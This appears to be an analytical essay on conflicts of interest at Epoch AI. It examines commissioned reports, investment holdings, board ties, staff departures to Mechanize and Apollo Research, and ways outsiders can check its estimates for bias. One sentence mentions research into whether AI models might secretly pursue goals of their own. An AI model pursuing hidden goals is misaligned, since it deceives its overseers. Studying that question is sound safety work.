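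In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader criticism of organisations that test AI models. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman compares this to investors in oil companies paying for the groups that monitor those companies. The article doesn't name Epoch AI, but much of the description fits it.

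Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict of interest would trust the work materially less. For Epoch AI, the answer depends on the type of work, since outsiders can recalculate a published growth rate but can't check a private consultation.

### Commissions from companies that Epoch AI measures

Google DeepMind paid for *AI in 2030*, which concludes that developers can keep increasing training compute at the current rate until 2030. Google sells AI services and designs its own chips, so it benefits if investors and governments believe this. In a notice at the front, Epoch AI states that the conclusions are the authors' own and not necessarily Google DeepMind's.

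The main conclusion of the report Google DeepMind commissioned was not new. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of the same question had already projected a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's web summary of the commissioned report, gives about 10²⁹ FLOP, half as much.

Epoch AI is less cautious in the full report's headline, where it writes that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models. But 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times its estimate for Grok 4. The 1,000-fold figure is correct only if "today's largest models" means models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP.

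Epoch AI also made a debatable choice about how much AI helps programmers. It knew of seven studies. Six found gains of 20–70%, and the seventh found a 20% slowdown. Epoch AI acknowledged in a footnote that the seventh was arguably the most thorough, but it assumed a 20% gain. That is at the low end of the six positive results, but a company that sells coding tools would prefer it to a slowdown. Readers can judge the choice because Epoch AI disclosed it.

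In mathematics, the report was too pessimistic about AI. Epoch AI wrote that AI had improved little at proving substantial new theorems without help. Within about a year, AI models were solving Erdős problems that had been open for decades. A report written to flatter an AI developer would be very unlikely to underestimate AI in this way.

Google DeepMind and xAI also paid Epoch AI to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities. If such payments raised clients' scores, Anthropic should be at a disadvantage, since its only listed project is the small 2024 pilot. But Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record is good evidence against a large bias towards clients, but a small one could go unnoticed when the best model is well ahead. It also can't rule out a bias towards Coefficient Giving's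 friends at Anthropic.

Google DeepMind also commissioned the paper behind the index's method, so a company whose models the index rates helped design it. The formula is the same for every developer, but the choice of benchmarks could favour some models. A researcher could test this by removing benchmarks one at a time and checking whether the scores of Google's models fell relative to others.

Early access to models can also make Epoch AI dependent on developers, because a developer that disliked its results could decline to offer the next model early. In June 2025 Sevilla was considering whether to test models before release and worried that confidentiality agreements would stop Epoch AI from sharing what it learned. Epoch AI has since tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra.

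### Shares in AI companies

Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most, presumably because these companies' shares would rise if AI became more important. This is a reasonable hedge for a research institute whose costs will probably rise as the AI industry grows.

Epoch AI publishes estimates of chip sales for listed companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom, so it could profit if a report raised their share prices. This incentive is probably small, and Epoch AI has far more to lose by upsetting its main funder. If Epoch AI held $1 million in Nvidia shares and a report raised the price by 1%, it would gain $10,000, or 0.2% of its 2025 spending.

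The actual holdings could be larger or smaller than in this example. In its public statement about the holdings, Epoch AI doesn't name the companies, give amounts or mention any rule against trading before it publishes. It could remove most of the concern by holding only broad index funds, or by disclosing its shares and not trading them around its own releases.

Investor clients raise a similar problem, with more money at stake. Epoch AI offers AI market forecasts on retainer and can monitor data centres outside its public database. A hedge fund could therefore learn that a data centre is delayed before a government that relies on the public database does. Epoch AI's contracts may restrict this, but its funding page doesn't state whether clients can see new figures before the public.

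### A board without outsiders

In January 2026 Epoch AI's board had four members: Jaime Sevilla, María de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Two of them run the organisation. Sevilla is its director, and de la Lama is its chief operating officer, according to Epoch AI's page *María de la Lama*.

The other two have worked for its main funder. Davidson was at Open Philanthropy while advising Epoch AI in 2022, according to *Announcing Epoch*. An older Redwood Research profile, *Ajeya Cotra*, describes Cotra as leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical research into catastrophic AI risks. Cotra was also on the board of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

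Davidson and Cotra know the field well, and having worked for a funder doesn't mean they follow its wishes. But if Coefficient Giving asked for something that Epoch AI's staff opposed, every board member would have ties to at least one side. The two executives also hold half the votes, so they could block any decision that needed a majority. Adding one or two directors with no connection to either organisation would be a simple improvement.

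Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* also lists five advisers, including Miles Brundage and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees. Advisers can offer other opinions but, unlike directors, can't overrule management. Epoch AI says its funding page covers conflicts of interest, but the page lists donors and clients, not the ties of individual directors, advisers or staff.

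### Apollo Research and Mechanize

Two of Epoch AI's founders left to start organisations with different aims. Marius Hobbhahn created Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, particularly whether models might secretly pursue goals of their own. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to enable "the full automation of the economy". Epoch AI's 2024 tax return lists him as president.

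According to Sevilla, three other employees also left to create Mechanize. They included Ege Erdil. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Erdil and Besiroglu had planned to stay at Epoch AI for about another month after the announcement. Holly Elmore, who runs the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the move seemed to confirm that Epoch AI's research "was directly feeding into frontier capability work".

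People who accuse Epoch AI of betrayal assume that it had promised to slow AI down or make it safer. In its founding announcement, Epoch AI described work on forecasting and AI strategy, and it now says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good. But it raised money and hired staff among people worried about AI risk, so some supporters could reasonably have expected something different.

The complaint that Epoch AI's work helps advance AI capabilities is stronger. Epoch AI accepts that some of its projects may help developers, provided their main purpose is to inform the public. Sevilla also wrote that Epoch AI might negotiate a fair price with former staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there. Its client list shows no deal with Mechanize, though the list may leave out deals under $30,000.

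For governments, the more important question is whether staff who hoped to sell automation exaggerated its value. In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a model of how AI could affect the whole economy. In GATE, automation can lead to explosive growth, with more than a fifth of each year's output reinvested in AI. Mechanize's business depends on a similar belief in the value of broad automation. But Epoch AI acknowledged that the model still needed calibrating with real data. Erdil had also argued that the most advanced AI was decades away, a claim unlikely to attract interest in a start-up.

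Mechanize is therefore a good reason to check GATE's assumptions but not a reason to doubt Epoch AI's chip count. A rule requiring staff to step back from related research once they start planning a company would reduce the concern, but Sevilla's statement about the departures doesn't mention one.

### Who chooses the questions

A funder can influence which studies Epoch AI does without changing any of the results. Other researchers can find mistakes in published estimates, but they have nothing to check if Epoch AI never did the study.

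Clients most directly influence which questions Epoch AI studies. OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark, EPRI for a study of electricity and Sequoia for research on a training method. Epoch AI accepts only projects that fit its mission and expects clients' feedback to help it find important questions. That feedback can make the research more useful, but organisations that can afford to commission research have more say in what Epoch AI measures.

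Coefficient Giving has left Epoch AI more freedom, since about 93% of its money is general support not tied to a specific project. Even so, its project grants can affect what governments learn. In January 2026 Epoch AI said that with a larger donation it could track data centres in China by satellite. In March Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for the public tracker, and in November Cottier and Bye published their study of Huawei's site at Horinger. The grant probably helped make the study possible, but it had no obvious effect on how they counted the cooling units.

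In January Epoch AI was also looking for funding to study how people in different countries, including China and India, use AI. A government in a country without leading AI developers might find that more useful than estimates of the largest data centres. But no such government is on the client list, and no listed donor has earmarked money for it.

Epoch AI's expertise also affects its choices. *AI in 2030* treats growth in compute as the main driver of AI progress, and better algorithms and data as important mainly because they let developers use more compute. Epoch AI has some of the best public data on compute. It would probably keep this bias towards compute even if its funders changed.

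### What outsiders can verify

Epoch AI has several safeguards, but some depend on trust:

| Safeguard | What outsiders can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of funders and clients | Names, dates and most donation amounts | Client payments, small donations and some small contracts |
| Open data and methods | Trends, sources and many individual estimates | Private benchmark problems and confidential reports |
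| Editorial independence | Whether Epoch AI publishes results that clients dislike | Contracts and comments on drafts |
| No lobbying or policy recommendations | Tax returns and public statements | Advice in private meetings |
| Disclosure of sponsors and data access | Whether a publication names its sponsor | Terms that neither side publishes |

The open data are the strongest safeguard because anyone can check them without trusting Epoch AI's motives. The funder list is useful but incomplete, and readers can't confirm the donors from the tax return because the public version omits their names. That return reports no lobbying, but it covers only $84,231 of spending. The 2025 return matters more because it covers Epoch AI's first year as an independent organisation.

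The promise of editorial independence is weaker than it may sound, because Epoch AI lists it among the questions it asks when choosing clients, not as a fixed requirement. A nearly identical list it published in June 2025 didn't include that question. Epoch AI could make the promise much easier to check by publishing a standard contract that gives it the right to release unwelcome results.

FrontierMath is the best practical test of Epoch AI's independence. OpenAI, an important client, had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI still published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had announced.

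### Replicating the estimates

Anyone can refit the trend in training compute from Epoch AI's downloadable database, which would reveal an arithmetic mistake but not a wrong figure in the data. A stronger check requires different evidence, such as Amazon's disclosure about its Trainium2 chips, OpenAI's lower score for o3 or the IEA's satellite tracking.

These checks are too few to establish how accurate the estimates are overall, and they don't point to a consistent bias. Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's chips probably made the industry look bigger than it was, while the wrong answers in FrontierMath made AI models look less capable, including those of the company that paid for the benchmark.

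A government could test for bias more directly. An analyst could randomly pick 15 models from Epoch AI's clients and 15 from other developers, estimate their training compute without looking at Epoch AI's figures, and then compare the results. If the differences were similar in both groups, payment probably wasn't affecting Epoch AI's estimates. At half a day per model, the test would take about three weeks. Leaks and missing disclosures would limit both sets of estimates.

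### Who vouches for Epoch AI

Epoch AI's ten published testimonials, all favourable, come from its own 2025 survey, so they are much weaker evidence than an outside check. Epoch AI didn't report how many people responded or whether any were critical.

Three of the ten respondents worked for organisations with financial ties to Epoch AI: Luke Muehlhauser for Coefficient Giving, Rohin Shah for Google DeepMind, and Rishi Bommasani for the Stanford institute that produces the AI Index. Shah said that Google DeepMind uses the method behind the capabilities index to understand its own unreleased models. This is good evidence that the method is useful, since a company gains nothing by misleading itself, but not much evidence that Epoch AI is neutral.

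Most of the other respondents also praised its usefulness. Only Abi Olvera directly addressed neutrality, and Olvera was describing Washington policy circles. An independent survey that included Epoch AI's critics and people who had stopped using its data would be far more informative.
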